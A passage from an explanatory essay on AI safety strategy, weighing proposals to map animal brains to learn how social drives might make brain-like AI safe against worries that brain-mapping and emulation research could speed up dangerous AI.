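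In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Marblestone and Payne asked Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are fiercely territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. By comparing their brains, researchers might find which circuits make an animal sociable. Marblestone and Payne report that new methods could cut the price of one map from a billion dollars to about $30 million.

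In July 2026 the White House's *Science* (2026) similarly suggested a federally funded team that could map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals. This work would give AI developers a biological model for systems that keep their impulses in check. Byrnes says he played some part in creating Marblestone and Payne's essay and that a White House document on funding priorities cites the essay, so the three endorsements are not independent.

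The invented figures from earlier show how such a project could reduce risk more than a general push. Suppose that better knowledge of social drives lowers the risk from brain-like AI from 15 per cent to 12, and that the chance that brain-like AI comes first stays at 10 per cent. The total risk falls from 19.5 to 19.2 per cent, three times the benefit of the original push. If people have to survive both kinds of AI, the total risk falls from 32 to 29.6 per cent. The project can do this without displacing language models, and it helps whenever brain-like AI arrives.

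However, the project would be less selective than Byrnes might like. It would map whole brains, including the cortex, and publish everything. Marblestone and Payne also promise that it would train students in brain-inspired AI engineering and end with a workshop to plan brain-inspired spin-offs. Those activities would help people build brain-like AI as well as make it safe.

Jason Shepherd, a neuroscientist at the University of Utah, raised a different worry in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for 'moonshot infrastructure' for connectomics*. He said large projects could squeeze out curiosity-driven research. Funding for the main American brain research programme had already fallen from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in fiscal year 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Marblestone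 and Payne want $30 million a year on top of existing budgets. If the money came out of existing grants instead, funding might be lost by the small laboratories that study the hypothalamus one cell group at a time, whose work Byrnes says a map can't replace.

### The case against emulation research

Bostrom feared that work on emulation would spill over into brain-like AI. The 2026 essay on emulation goes further, arguing that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", and that a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish. In the essay's view, a true emulation of a person would still be very helpful, because that person could become more intelligent and protect humanity from other AI.

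The danger comes from partial brain emulations, such as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron or a working copy of a mouse's cortex. While the project was still trying to get from a mouse to a human, somebody else could take the mouse cortex, enlarge it many times and train it as an ordinary AI. Projects would also be tempted to use machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure. That might make the emulation more capable, but each gap filled this way would make it less like a person, and its likeness to a person was the reason to expect it to be safe.

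One reader objected that the spillover hardly matters, because AI companies can easily find new abilities without it. The author replied that the plan for emulation contradicts this, because an emulated person could rescue humanity only with an ability that the companies' AIs lacked. The project would have to get that ability into a computer before it had a complete person, and others could take it then. The reader's objection is stronger if the companies reach superintelligence before the project has produced anything worth taking.

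Byrnes and the author agree about projects that aim at a complete emulation but disagree about mapping alone. The author suspects that research which is safe because it avoids the workings of intelligence will fail for the same reason, since researchers may have to understand how a mind thinks to know what it will do when it is clever enough to change itself. The author is also wary of anyone who offers a lot of safety for a little acceleration, because researchers have made such offers before with bad results. Byrnes accepts that history as a reason for suspicion but thinks people still have to judge each proposal on its merits.

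Their deeper disagreement is about how long people can delay general AI. The author thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it for a long time, even when researchers work only with ideas. In that case, a slightly better chance of making AI safe wouldn't justify shortening a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years. Byrnes considers such a pause extremely unlikely. He points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and nobody is responsible for checking it. If brain-like AI is coming anyway, he would accept a small risk of hastening it to gain knowledge that might make it kind.

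Timing is a problem for Byrnes's plan too. He imagines a rough map of a human brain in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and researchers might then need years to make sense of it. But he thinks general AI will more likely than not arrive within twenty years. Maps of mouse and vole brains could be ready much sooner, but he worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

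The emulation essay allows one exception, in which it might be worth racing to finish an emulation. If Flourish, Astera or another group had already discovered the brain's learning algorithm but hadn't yet turned it into a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to reveal. But a company in that position would have good reasons to keep the discovery secret, so the people deciding whether to race might not know about it.
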